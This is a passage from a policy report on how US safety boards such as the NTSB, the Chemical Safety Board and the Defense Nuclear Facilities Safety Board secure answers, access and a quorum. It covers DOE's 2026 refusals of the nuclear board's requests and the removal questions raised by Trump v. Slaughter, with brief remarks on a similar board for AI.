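On February 26, 2026, the NTSB (2026) released a letter to the leaders of those committees, signed by its chair, Jennifer Homendy, and three other members. They wrote that the bill would address "a few" of the recommendations but not fully carry out all of them, and that they could not support it in its current form. The NTSB also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its advice. A month later, in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), it reversed its position.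 It thanked the committees for accepting its technical help and concluded that the revised text would address its recommendations once the agencies had done what the bill required. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

No law makes Congress answer the NTSB, but the committees changed their bill within four weeks of the letter. The near passage of the Senate's version and the families of the victims probably helped. Still, this is a clear example of a board using its reputation to decide what counts as compliance, and any member of Congress could read the comparison.

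The two chambers then failed to reconcile their bills before the August recess. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained on July 27 that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps behind the crash. This was harsh on the FAA, because by then the FAA and the Army had agreed to close the helicopter route and to stop relying on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart by sight, as WTOP reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

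In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On November 17 the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reported that they announced it outside the Capitol at an event organized by the victims' families. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, supported the deal but wanted alerts built into the cockpit instead of portable devices, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026).

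The committees had not settled the rules for military aircraft, although the Army helicopter had been flying with its ADS-B Out switched off. The Army had answered the NTSB in May, agreeing with seven of its eight recommendations or at least with their intent. Yet CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* (2026) reported that in late November the Army was planning to resume training flights near the airport. Lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and on November 30 the Army told Congress that it would wait. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that the Army now hoped to start in January and that the FAA, whose approval it needs, had not yet received a formal request. In early December 2026, 22 months after the collision, Congress had not passed a final bill.

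### Recommendations to chemical companies

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) copies much of the NTSB's design. Congress created it in 1990, in amendments to the Clean Air Act, to investigate accidental chemical releases. It cannot fine companies or order them to change anything.

The duty to answer the CSB's recommendations is in section 7412(r)(6) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Secretary of Labor, whose department regulates workplace safety, must each answer a recommendation in writing within 180 days, twice the time the Transportation Secretary gets. They must say whether they will issue the rules or orders the CSB recommends, and must give reasons if they decline, act only in part or depart from the CSB's timetable. The subsection puts no such duty on companies, trade associations or state governments, which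 receive many of the CSB's recommendations.

Companies sometimes comply anyway. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers. That August the CSB issued an urgent recommendation that BP appoint an independent panel to examine the safety culture at its US refineries. BP appointed one, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, and it reported in January 2007. But BP was under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and intense press coverage, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would respond to the same advice without that pressure.

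The CSB has had much more trouble with the workplace safety agency, OSHA, which does have to answer it. Fine particles of sugar, metal, plastic and many other materials can explode when they hang in the air. In a 2006 study the CSB counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers, and recommended that OSHA issue a dust standard for general industry. OSHA instead increased inspections under its existing rules. In February 2008 sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, killing 14 people.

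The House passed a bill that spring to force OSHA to write the standard, but the Senate did not. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009. The CSB voted in July 2013 to classify OSHA's response as unacceptable, and in 2017 OSHA dropped the project from its regulatory agenda. The CSB had made a specific recommendation, had a legal right to an answer, and could point to a long list of deaths and a new disaster that matched its warning, but it still did not get the rule. OSHA would have had to write it for thousands of very different workplaces, whose owners had reason to resist it. The workers at risk were spread across many industries, and no single organization spoke for them.

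### Whether deaths make the difference

Helicopter Route 4, near Reagan National Airport, is the best evidence that deaths make an agency follow safety advice. After a near miss, the FAA ignored a working group's advice to move or remove the route. It closed part of the route after a crash killed 67 people, but by then the NTSB had also made a public recommendation that the FAA had to answer. We therefore can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the NTSB's standing, although the FAA's quick restrictions after the crash suggest that the deaths mattered more.

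But the FAA does not always act on the NTSB's advice. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB sent it 25 new recommendations. The NTSB closed 10 of them with the FAA's response rated unacceptable, and another was still open with that rating 17 years after the crash, Homendy (2026) testified in February. That is a failure rate of at least 40 percent, well above the FAA's average since 2000. In 2016 the NTSB also recommended requiring flight data recorders on charter and commuter aircraft. It has repeated that recommendation five times, and Featherston and colleagues found that the accidents that prompted it to do so killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

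Cost and control explain these differences better than the number of deaths. The FAA could close a helicopter route quickly, by itself, and without making anyone buy equipment. Requiring recorders and ADS-B In would cost many aircraft owners money. Nobody died in Norristown, but the transit agency lowered its speed limits because it was cheap.

Deaths do seem to matter less directly, because bereaved relatives keep pressing Congress after reporters have moved on. Relatives of the Flight 5342 victims attended the hearings, met lawmakers and organized the event at which the November agreement became public. Relatives of the Colgan victims had lobbied for the 2010 law. In terms of the formula, relatives raise both the chance that somebody takes up a refusal and the damage the refusal does. A fairer test would compare similar recommendations after fatal and nonfatal accidents, allowing for their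 cost, and the NTSB's public database has the raw data for it.

This is a serious problem for boards that deal with hazards before they cause a disaster. The DNFSB can estimate how many workers a tritium fire might kill, but it has no victims or wreckage to show, and DOE can dispute its assumptions. The people with the most at stake work at the plant, and some depend on DOE or its contractors for their jobs. Local watchdog groups and the trade press followed the tritium dispute closely, but few others did.

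In that case, Congress added workers' safety to the Board's mission, but DOE still issued its final refusal two weeks later. Pressure from Congress had settled whether the Board could advise on workers' safety, but it had not made the buildings safer.

Near misses can sometimes push an agency to act as a disaster would, but only if people outside the agency know about them. Senators questioned Bedford about thousands of close calls around Reagan National, and he acknowledged the FAA's data, but only after the collision. If the FAA had been required to publish those figures each year with its reasons for leaving Route 4 open, pilots, airlines and local members of Congress would have had grounds to object before the collision. Proposals for an AI version of the NTSB face the same difficulty, since an investigator that waits for accidents has little to publish before the first serious one.

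## Access to sites, staff and documents

Weapons plants are closed to the public, so people usually hear about a near miss at one only if the DNFSB does. The Board depends on DOE for most of what it knows. Its engineers have to see the equipment, read the safety analysis or talk to the operators before they can judge whether something needs fixing. Congress therefore gave the Board a broad right of access, and for most of its history the Board had few complaints about access. In 2026 DOE began refusing the Board's requests in large numbers, and the Board's main remedy was to report the refusals to Congress.

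### The legal right

Section 2286c of Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Energy to cooperate fully with the Board and give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that the Board "considers necessary" for its responsibilities. The Board, not DOE, therefore judges what it needs.

The Secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or who does not need the information for their duties. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reads these exceptions as applying to individuals. On that reading, DOE could keep a secret document from an engineer without a clearance, but could not decide that the Board as a whole did not need it.

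Every January and July the Board must send Congress a list of the written requests that the Secretary denied in the previous six months. The Secretary must send a matching list with the reason for each denial. The law sets no penalty for a denial, even one that falls outside the two exceptions.

### Inspectors at the sites

The Board has resident inspectors at Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee. They watch work in progress, attend meetings and produce weekly reports. Some other sites, including Nevada, get only a monthly report.

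The weekly reports cover events that would rarely make the news otherwise. In March 2023 a short circuit set off the sprays that protect air filters from fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building. According to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Uncontaminated water accidentally released into basement of LANL plutonium facility*, the sprays released 4,700 gallons of water, and about 300 gallons overflowed into the basement. The inspectors described the accident in a report dated four days later and followed the cleanup in two more. They also mentioned that the contractor might ask to disconnect the sprays, as NNSA's local office had allowed at another Los Alamos building in 2021 based on computer modeling. Readers learned about this possible change to a safety system before anyone had approved it, though the reports generally came out about three weeks after the events.

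### Order 140.1 and the law of 2019

DOE first challenged the Board's access on a large scale in 2018 with Order 140.1, which also limited "public health and safety" to people outside a site's boundaries. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the Board's access to the contractors, who run the plants from day to day. DOE also claimed the authority to decide what access the Board should have, and to withhold "predecisional" material, meaning the drafts and internal advice that officials exchange before a decision.

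The Board objected to the order and questioned DOE officials about it at a public hearing. In December 2019, about 19 months after DOE issued the order, Congress amended the law to limit the Secretary's power to deny access. The amendment also forbade the Board to publish information that the law protects from disclosure, including "deliberative process information". Congress had no reason to forbid this unless it expected the Board to receive such material. According to the Board, GAO later concluded that DOE had been wrong to claim the decision about access for itself, and that the law had entitled the Board to predecisional material even before the change.

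The disputes continued after the new law. In a July 2020 report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board listed one outright denial of access and complained of several delays. NNSA had barred the Board's inspector at Pantex from watching a group of experts deliberate about the safety of work on nuclear explosives. The Board wanted to see how the group weighed safety problems, which it could not learn from the group's conclusions alone. Ten days later NNSA's administrator offered access as a "trial", but let the chairs of such groups exclude the inspector. The Board replied that it had a right to observe every phase.

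In 2021 Congress told DOE and the Board to agree on how access would work in practice. They signed a memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022, and a supplementary agreement that June. The two documents covered the Board's access to meetings, schedules, site databases and drafts of DOE's safety rules. DOE also replaced Order 140.1 with a version that acknowledged the Board's right to predecisional material.

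Access then seems to have gone smoothly for about three years. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022) reported no denials for the period in which the agencies signed the memorandum. The Board reported none for the first half of 2024 either, and DNFSB (2025) again reported none to Congress on July 1, 2025.

### Delays before denials

For five months in 2025, the Board's staff made unanswered requests to discuss fire protection at PULSE, a laboratory about 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert. Scientists there set off high explosives next to plutonium, in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction, to check that old weapons would still work. NNSA's leaders were considering whether to exempt the laboratory from DOE's requirements for automatic fire suppression, occupant safety and underground facilities. NNSA's own experts had concluded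 that an exemption was not technically justifiable, but its leaders conditionally approved one while the Board was still waiting for a discussion.

The law does little about this kind of delay, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's January 2026 report to Congress shows. The Secretary had not formally denied any request, so the Board had no denials to list. It still described five concerns, including the exemption at PULSE and a briefing on DOE staff cuts that the department had not scheduled. But the law did not require it to report delays, and a less determined board could truthfully have told Congress that DOE had denied no requests.

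The Board's staff asked DOE to list, by December 18, 2025, the regulations it was considering letting expire. DOE neither sent the list nor refused. In May 2026 it issued a rule that added expiry provisions to several of its regulations, which made the request pointless.

### The memorandum of March 10

On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials, James McConnell for NNSA and Greg Sosson for the office that cleans up old nuclear sites, sent the department's site managers new instructions for dealing with the Board. They told employees to cooperate with requests within the Board's authority. Employees who thought a request might fall outside it, or were unsure, were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and the department's lawyers. The instructions would override DOE's existing orders until the department could rewrite them.

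McConnell and Sosson gave several reasons. They argued that Congress had made the Board an advisory body with specific functions, and said field offices had complained that its staff sometimes asked for things outside those functions. Some buildings at the weapons sites have nothing to do with defense or contain no nuclear material, and the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons themselves from the Board's functions. The officials also argued that the Board could review only safety standards already in force, so DOE should not send it drafts, and that the department had to protect the confidentiality of advice to the President and the Secretary.

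The argument about jurisdiction is the most serious of these. The Board has a right of access to what it needs "to carry out its responsibilities", and those responsibilities have limits. If the Board alone decided those limits, it could in principle demand papers about anything at a weapons site. The Board replies that Congress plainly gave it this judgment and gave the Secretary only the two narrow grounds for refusal. The wording favors the Board, but under either reading no neutral party can settle a disagreement about the limits.

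On weapons, the Board pointed out that the two officials had left out the sentence after the exclusion, which gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other functions. The Board agrees that it does not oversee the design of weapons. But it does oversee the safety of workers and neighbors when a plant assembles or dismantles them, and it could hardly do that without knowing how the weapons behave.

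DOE's case is weakest on drafts. In 2019 Congress forbade the Board to publish such material, which addressed the legitimate concern that officials may argue less frankly before a decision if outsiders will read what they write. The Board is also part of the executive branch, so sending it a draft does not make the draft public. DOE's revised order, adopted after the 2019 law and still in effect at the time, recognized the Board's right to predecisional information.

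The drafts mattered a great deal because DOE was rewriting many of its safety rules at the time. The department had stopped using the system through which its own experts and the Board commented on proposed directives. The Board asked for draft changes to the rule that protects workers from radiation, and for a memorandum by the Secretary about removing from DOE's rules the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It had received neither by the end of April. Officials are much less likely to reopen a final rule in response to advice than to change a draft.

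Some career officials said DOE had not answered certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum, which McConnell and Sosson did not mention. That argument has some merit, since the Board's only remaining member cannot issue a formal recommendation alone. But the staff make most requests for documents and meetings, and the Board had delegated some of its functions to them.

The Board's acting general counsel raised the legal objections with DOE's and NNSA's lawyers on March 18 and asked for a meeting. They had not replied when Patricia Lee, the remaining member, wrote to Secretary Wright on April 29.

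### What DOE withheld

In its July 10 report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board called its access problems "the most significant in its history" and listed eight explicit denials between January and June 2026.

| What the Board wanted | NNSA's response |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular call on safety and operations at all NNSA's sites | The call was only for NNSA and its contractors |
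| Reports from managers at the Nevada site, issued every two weeks | Stopped sending them, then sent them with parts blacked out |
| The schedule of safety analysis work in Nevada | Stopped sending it, then sent it with parts blacked out |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | They contained deliberative or predecisional information |
| To observe planning meetings on upgrades to buildings and equipment | The meetings were predecisional and mostly about facilities outside the Board's remit |
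| Technical reviews behind two exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | The reviews were for internal use |
| To observe meetings of the council that plans the Nevada experiments | The Board would not be invited, after an "internal review" |
| The council's schedule of experiments | It went beyond the Board's mission |

NNSA did not claim in any of these answers that a particular engineer lacked a clearance. Its answers about the Board's remit come closer to the exception for people who do not need the information, but NNSA applied it to the whole Board. Not all the denials resulted from the March instructions, since NNSA refused to let the Board back on the safety call on January 28, six weeks before McConnell and Sosson signed those instructions.

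The Board lost some access that had long been routine. Its staff had observed the planning meetings on upgrades since NNSA began holding them a decade earlier. In some cases NNSA stopped sending reports without telling the Board, and the staff had to ask for them again.

The Pantex exemptions may matter more than the meetings. NNSA's safety official had approved requests to exempt two projects permanently from the part of DOE's regulations that requires a safety analysis. The Board wanted the reviews by NNSA's experts because it could not check the technical basis for the decision without them.

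The Board was also unable to finish a safety review it had begun. Workers at Pantex use electrical testers when they assemble, repair and take apart nuclear explosives. The testers confirm that certain safety components work, and the plant's safety analysis relies on the program that controls the testers, because stray electrical energy in a nuclear explosive can be very dangerous. The Board's staff asked for 33 documents and met NNSA and its contractors about the testers in January and February. On March 11, the day after the date on the new instructions, NNSA paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. In July, the Board told Congress that it had been unable to conduct the review.

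The Board had not finished enough of the work to know whether the testers were safe, and DOE has its own specialists who check such equipment. But the pause removed an outside opinion on a hazard that only a few people are allowed to study.

Besides the eight denials, the Board listed requests that it called "constructively denied" because DOE had left them unanswered for so long. One was for a draft plan to speed up the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, which the Board's staff had asked to see by October 2025. An NNSA memorandum on the plan had mentioned reducing safety analysis requirements and reconsidering controls against accidental chain reactions. The Board had to invent the new label, which closed part of the gap that the January report had exposed. In April Lee had asked Wright either to fulfill the requests or to deny them himself, but Wright did neither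 before the Board reported to Congress.

The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group in New Mexico, reported in June that the Board's staff considered the new denials worse than those of 2018.

### The reports that stopped

The Board had stopped publishing many of its reports by July 23. It said on its website that it was not posting weekly, monthly or other technical reports "while the board works with DOE on the document sensitivity review process". According to Exchange Monitor, a Board spokesperson said DOE had not responded to the July 10 report. DOE did not immediately comment.

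The Board did not say in that notice whether DOE had asked for the suspension. The suspension could have an innocent explanation, since reports from weapons plants can contain details that would help an enemy. At the end of 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Board put its technical documents through a new DOE security check. But the 2026 suspension cut off the public's most regular source of information about the plants in the same month that the Board accused DOE of withholding information from it.

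The Board could still write to Congress, and its technical director, Jonathan Plaue, briefed a committee of New Mexico legislators on August 13. By autumn at least some of the staff's findings were reaching the press again. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) drew on a September staff report about the underground waste repository in New Mexico, though one article does not show that the Board had resumed regular publication.

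### Nevada and Savannah River at the end of 2026

DOE had still not restored full access in Nevada by late November. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) listed managers' unredacted reports, schedules of hazardous work and the site's databases among the things the Board had told Congress it could not see. NNSA had cut off the databases in February, although the 2022 agreement covered them. An Arms Control Association briefing on November 12 also treated the denials as continuing. Its organizers connected them with "Project Velocity", a DOE effort that they think appears intended to weaken safety rules and oversight as weapons production grows.

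The missing schedules and databases matter particularly in Nevada because the Board has no resident inspector there to notice what is going on. Geologic faults run through the tunnels of the PULSE laboratory there, and the Board's engineers worry that an earthquake could knock equipment onto an experiment and set off its explosives. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* reported that DOE had told the Board in December 2024 that NNSA planned to study the faults. The Board said in 2026 that nobody had done anything substantial since. DOE plans to expand the laboratory, which would allow more frequent experiments.

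At Savannah River, the Board could still investigate an accident and publish what it found. On October 28, 2026, radioactive material caught fire in a sealed box at the national laboratory there. According to the Associated Press' *Fire at South Carolina national lab* (2026), the site's first statement was that no contamination had been reported outside the building. The Board's one-page report, released on November 30, gave much more detail. According to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*, workers were recovering a rare form of plutonium and trying to remove residue from filters. They had done this before with small amounts, but were using "orders of magnitude greater quantities" that day when the residue reacted and caught fire.

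The extinguishing system failed to put the fire out and released its chemical into the room, where it irritated a worker's skin and eyes and left the worker briefly short of breath. The fire burned for 45 minutes. Security delayed some emergency responders because their badges lacked the right designations. Tests found no contamination. NNSA replied that the public had never been at risk and that it was reviewing its emergency plans. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought the errors could have led to something much worse.

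The report took 33 days to appear, not much longer than the usual three weeks for a weekly report in 2023. It is good evidence that the Board's inspectors could still do useful work, at least where they were on site and DOE had not specifically restricted their access. None of the eight denials was specific to Savannah River. But the Board needs different information to prevent a fire than to explain one. It would have learned about risks before an accident from the schedules, planning meetings and draft rules that DOE withheld elsewhere.

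### Making a right of access enforceable

The Secretary's duty to respond begins only when the Board issues a recommendation, and the Board needs evidence to make one. An agency that wants to avoid an embarrassing refusal can therefore withhold documents, which is easier than writing a vague answer. The Board may then never learn enough to make the recommendation, in which case there would be no refusal for the public to see.

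Reporting a denial to Congress is itself only advice. Members may hold a hearing, change the law or attach conditions to DOE's budget, but they do not have to do anything. The 2018 dispute is the best evidence that such complaints can work, since Congress sided with the Board on every main point. But the remedy is slow, as the change took 19 months. It is also fragile, because in 2026 DOE's officials used some arguments that Congress had legislated against in 2019.

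The Board can issue subpoenas under section 2286b, but using that power against DOE would be awkward. Both agencies belong to the executive branch, the Justice Department would normally represent both in court, and judges are reluctant to settle disputes between officials who answer to the same President. A board created to advise private companies, such as AI developers, would not have this problem, because a court can readily order a company to hand over documents.

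Simple changes to the statute could remove some of DOE's options for resisting requests. Congress could set a deadline, say 30 days, after which an unanswered request would count as a denial, so the Board would not need a separate category for unanswered requests. It could require the Secretary to sign each denial personally and name the legal ground, which would have forced Wright to decide whether he agreed with the field offices. It could also name someone outside both agencies to rule on whether a request is within the Board's jurisdiction, with DOE continuing to provide the information until the ruling.

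Even a prompt ruling would not have helped at PULSE unless NNSA had to wait for it. NNSA's leaders approved the exemption while the Board's staff were still waiting for an answer, and NNSA lost nothing by not answering. Congress could bar DOE from granting a safety exemption until the Board has received the documents behind it and had a fixed time to comment. DOE could still reject the Board's advice after that. But DOE's own project would be delayed for as long as it withheld the documents. That comes close to giving the Board a temporary veto, and Congress has so far refused to give it any veto.

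## Appointments, quorum and removal

The Board cannot currently issue a formal recommendation, because it has one member and needs three to vote. Its staff still inspect plants and write letters, but the Secretary is only required to publicly accept or reject formal recommendations. A president can therefore suspend the duty to respond by leaving seats empty, without Congress repealing the law.

### Terms that run on empty seats

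A member's five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat ends, even if the seat is empty, so a slow nomination or Senate confirmation shortens the new member's service. Patricia Lee, the remaining member, joined in July 2024, nearly two years into a term that ends in October 2027. She cannot serve a second term because the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* allows one only to members whom the Senate confirmed more than two years into their first, and she was confirmed about three months too early.

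Members whose terms had expired could once stay until a successor arrived. Congress ended this in the defense authorization act of December 2019. Board officials told GAO that the change was meant to force turnover among members who were not working cooperatively. A member must now leave when the term ends unless the departure would cause the Board to lose its quorum. This exception applies when the Board has three members, but not when it has two, because it has already lost its quorum.

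The same act gave the President 180 days after a term expires to either nominate someone or send the Senate Armed Services Committee the reasons for not doing so and a plan for making a nomination. If the plan fails, the President must send another report at least every 90 days. The law sets no penalty for missing these deadlines.

### How the Board fell to one member

The Board last had five members in 2017. From 2019 through 2022 it never had fewer than three, but losing one would have left it without a quorum. A member resigned in October 2023.

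| Date | Members | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2 | A resignation costs the Board its quorum for the first time |
| July 2024 | 3 | Lee joins and restores the quorum |
| January 31, 2025 | 2 | Chair Joyce Connery retires, and the Board loses its quorum again |
| October 18, 2025 | 1 | Acting chair Thomas Summers finishes his second term |
| October 2027 | 0, if nobody else joins | Lee's term ends |

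The first loss of quorum, under President Biden, did less damage because Congress had prepared for it. A December 2022 amendment lets the chair use most of the Board's powers for up to a year after the Board loses its quorum. The chair must notify Congress, wait 30 days, and get another member to agree to any recommendation. The Board had two members when it issued Recommendation 2023-1, on moving radioactive material, in January 2024. Judging by the dates, Connery issued it under the amendment. DOE accepted it that May.

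Summers and Lee could have done the same for much of 2025, but they issued no recommendation. When Summers left in October, Lee had no one to agree with her and could not use the power. The one-year limit ended it altogether around the end of January 2026, and the Board now needs two new members to regain it.

*Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* (Malone) reports that the White House told the Seattle Times in the autumn of 2025 that it was interviewing possible nominees. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the Board had also sent the White House a list of candidates. But in November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still complaining that the White House had not nominated enough people. Congress had not loosened the rules by the middle of that year either. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *42 U.S.C. § 2286*,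 includes laws up to Public Law 119-99 and lists no amendment after December 2022.

Presidents can fill board seats faster when they want to. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, also lost its quorum in January 2025. Mondaq's *U.S. Senate Restores NLRB Quorum* reports that it regained one after nearly 12 months, when two new members took their seats. Employers and unions with pending cases had reason to want that board working. But the DNFSB's advice mostly creates expenses for the department that receives it, and the people it protects are scattered around a few remote sites.

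### What continues without a quorum

Before he left, Summers delegated some of the Board's authority to senior staff, including the power to issue reporting requirements to DOE, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Inspections and technical reviews continued. Board officials told GAO that hearings and recommendations would both stop, although the statute allows fewer than three members to hold a hearing. They may have meant that the Board must vote to call one.

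On October 10, 2025, eight days before Summers left, the Board published a review of the plutonium building at Los Alamos. According to Shetty, it found that DOE was putting new production capability ahead of safety projects, and that some of the building's safety assumptions "cannot be technically verified". The Board has long wanted such buildings to have ventilation that keeps working after an accident and filters the air. DOE prefers a passive design, which could let unfiltered air escape. The disagreement matters because the building is supposed to make 30 plutonium pits a year by 2030. DOE must accept or reject a recommendation but not a review, and the Board had too few members to turn its findings into a recommendation.

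The delegation to staff may also be open to challenge. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members of the labor board could not keep deciding cases after its membership fell below three, which undermined almost 600 decisions. The Court did not decide whether powers a board has already delegated to its staff survive the loss of a quorum. Summers made his delegation while the chair's backup power was in effect, and that power has since expired. DOE could argue that the staff's authority expired with it.

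So far, some career officials have only cited the missing quorum to explain unanswered requests. Lee has replied that DOE must cooperate anyway. The law supports this, because DOE's duty to give the Board access does not depend on how many members the Board has.

Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone in October 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the Board lacked a quorum, though she called the concern rational. The second gap had then lasted only nine months, too short a time to reveal much.

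### A chairman who wanted to abolish the Board

In June 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, a Republican and former submarine officer, proposed closing the Board. He made the case in a private letter to Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the letter and reported on it that October.

Sullivan regarded the Board as a relic of the Cold War. He argued that DOE now had its own safety regulators and that the country no longer needed a separate agency to check them. Closing or shrinking the Board would also fit President Trump's plan to cut the federal workforce. The budget office had asked agencies for such ideas, though probably few agency heads proposed closing or shrinking their own agency.

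Part of Sullivan's argument was reasonable. DOE had built up internal oversight that did not exist in 1988, and the Board issued no recommendations in 2016 or 2017, so it was fair to ask what the government was getting for about $30 million a year. But DOE's internal regulators report to the same Secretary who has to deliver the weapons, and a better internal office does not remove that conflict of interest. Quarrels among the Board's members, including Sullivan, may also have contributed to the lack of recommendations.

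Only Congress could abolish the Board, and it did not. Sullivan resigned early in 2018. That August his successor, Bruce Hamilton, announced a reorganization that would have cut the staff by about a third and moved more of the remaining staff to the sites. Congress blocked the plan by forbidding the Board to spend money on it. Congress has protected the Board from open attempts to close or shrink it, but Congress cannot nominate members.

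### Dismissals and closure plans elsewhere

Other safety boards have lost members more abruptly. Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board in 1987 to evaluate the science behind DOE's nuclear waste plans and report to Congress and the Secretary of Energy. The President must choose its 11 part-time members from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences, which keeps out unqualified people. The Academy's nominating role gives it no say in removals, and in 2025 Trump dismissed all but one of the members.

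In January 2025, within days of Trump's return to office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. One was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden had set up on the model of the NTSB to study major hacks. The board never finished its investigation into how Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies.

In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chair, though by law members can be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown sued to get his job back. The NTSB still had a quorum, and four of its members signed the February 2026 letter criticizing the House's aviation bill. But Brown's dismissal showed the remaining members that they could be removed too.

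The main threat to the Chemical Safety Board has been closure. Each of Trump's first-term budgets, starting with fiscal year 2018, proposed eliminating it, but Congress kept funding it. His budget for 2026 proposed closure again, on the grounds that the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA could already do the same work. As the dust explosions showed, though, the board sometimes needed to criticize OSHA itself.

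The chemical board has also kept working through the kind of member shortage that has badly hampered the DNFSB. For more than a year from the spring of 2020, its chair, Katherine Lemos, was its only member. The board treated her as a quorum of one, and she continued to approve investigation reports. The agency ran poorly, with staff vacancies and a backlog of cases, but companies still received findings and recommendations.

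### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, without claiming any of the causes that the law required. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress could not protect the commissioners from dismissal. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President, so anyone who uses that power on the President's behalf must be removable at will. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when protecting the members of many other commissions.

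Unlike the FTC, a safety board that only gives advice does not write binding rules, judge cases or sue companies. The majority recognized that such bodies might be different. It did not overturn the idea that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not be subject to the President's removal power, and it declined to define where executive power ends. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history.

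The ruling changed little for the DNFSB, because Section 2286 fixes its members' terms but does not limit the President's power to remove them. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court had listed the Board among agencies that Congress calls independent without restricting the President's power to remove their leaders. Trump could have dismissed Summers and Lee in 2025, but he didn't need to, since expiring terms were already reducing the Board's membership.

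It is less certain whether Congress could now protect advisers from removal. The best argument that it could comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which the *Slaughter* majority cited. In *Buckley*, the Court held that people appointed by leaders of Congress could investigate and report but not enforce the law. A board that studies hazards and makes recommendations fits that description well. But Congress placed the DNFSB in the executive branch and let it issue subpoenas and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. A president's lawyers would argue that at least some of those powers are executive.

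The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board are in a weaker position because they deal directly with private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the majority's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a congressional mandate "against private parties". The NTSB hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended, and both boards can subpoena companies.

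If that reading holds, Congress has to choose between giving a board binding power and protecting its members from removal. A safety board with a veto would exercise executive power, so the President could fire members who used it. Congress might lawfully protect the members of a board that can only demand an answer. The Court has not decided whether it can, and the dissenters predicted "chaos" over questions like this, so a new board should not depend on courts upholding that protection.

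### Making a board harder to empty

The simplest fix is to let members stay until successors arrive, as the DNFSB's did before 2019 and the NTSB's still do. Summers could then have remained in October 2025, though the Board would still have lost its quorum when Connery retired, since no rule can make a member stay. The objection is that members chosen by a previous president can serve past their terms, especially if the Senate refuses to confirm anyone new. Congress had a real example in 2019 of a board whose members could not work together. A two-year limit on extra service would meet most of this objection, but members could still be dismissed.

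Congress could also change the quorum so that a majority of the sitting members could issue recommendations, with the number of votes printed on each. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes as ways to limit presidential influence after *Slaughter*, because a few loyal members cannot misuse a commission that needs more members to act. That makes sense for an agency that writes regulations, but it has the opposite effect on an advisory board, because the agency receiving the advice benefits when the board cannot issue any. If only one member remained under the majority rule, the Secretary would have to formally answer a single person's opinion. That seems acceptable because it only requires a letter, though DOE might reasonably take such recommendations less seriously.

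Several bodies could share the appointments. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has 12 members, three chosen by each party's leaders in each chamber. The head of GAO appoints the 17 members of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress on what the government should pay hospitals and doctors. No president can empty either body by failing to nominate members. *Buckley* permits these appointment methods only for boards without enforcement powers, so a regulator could not use them.

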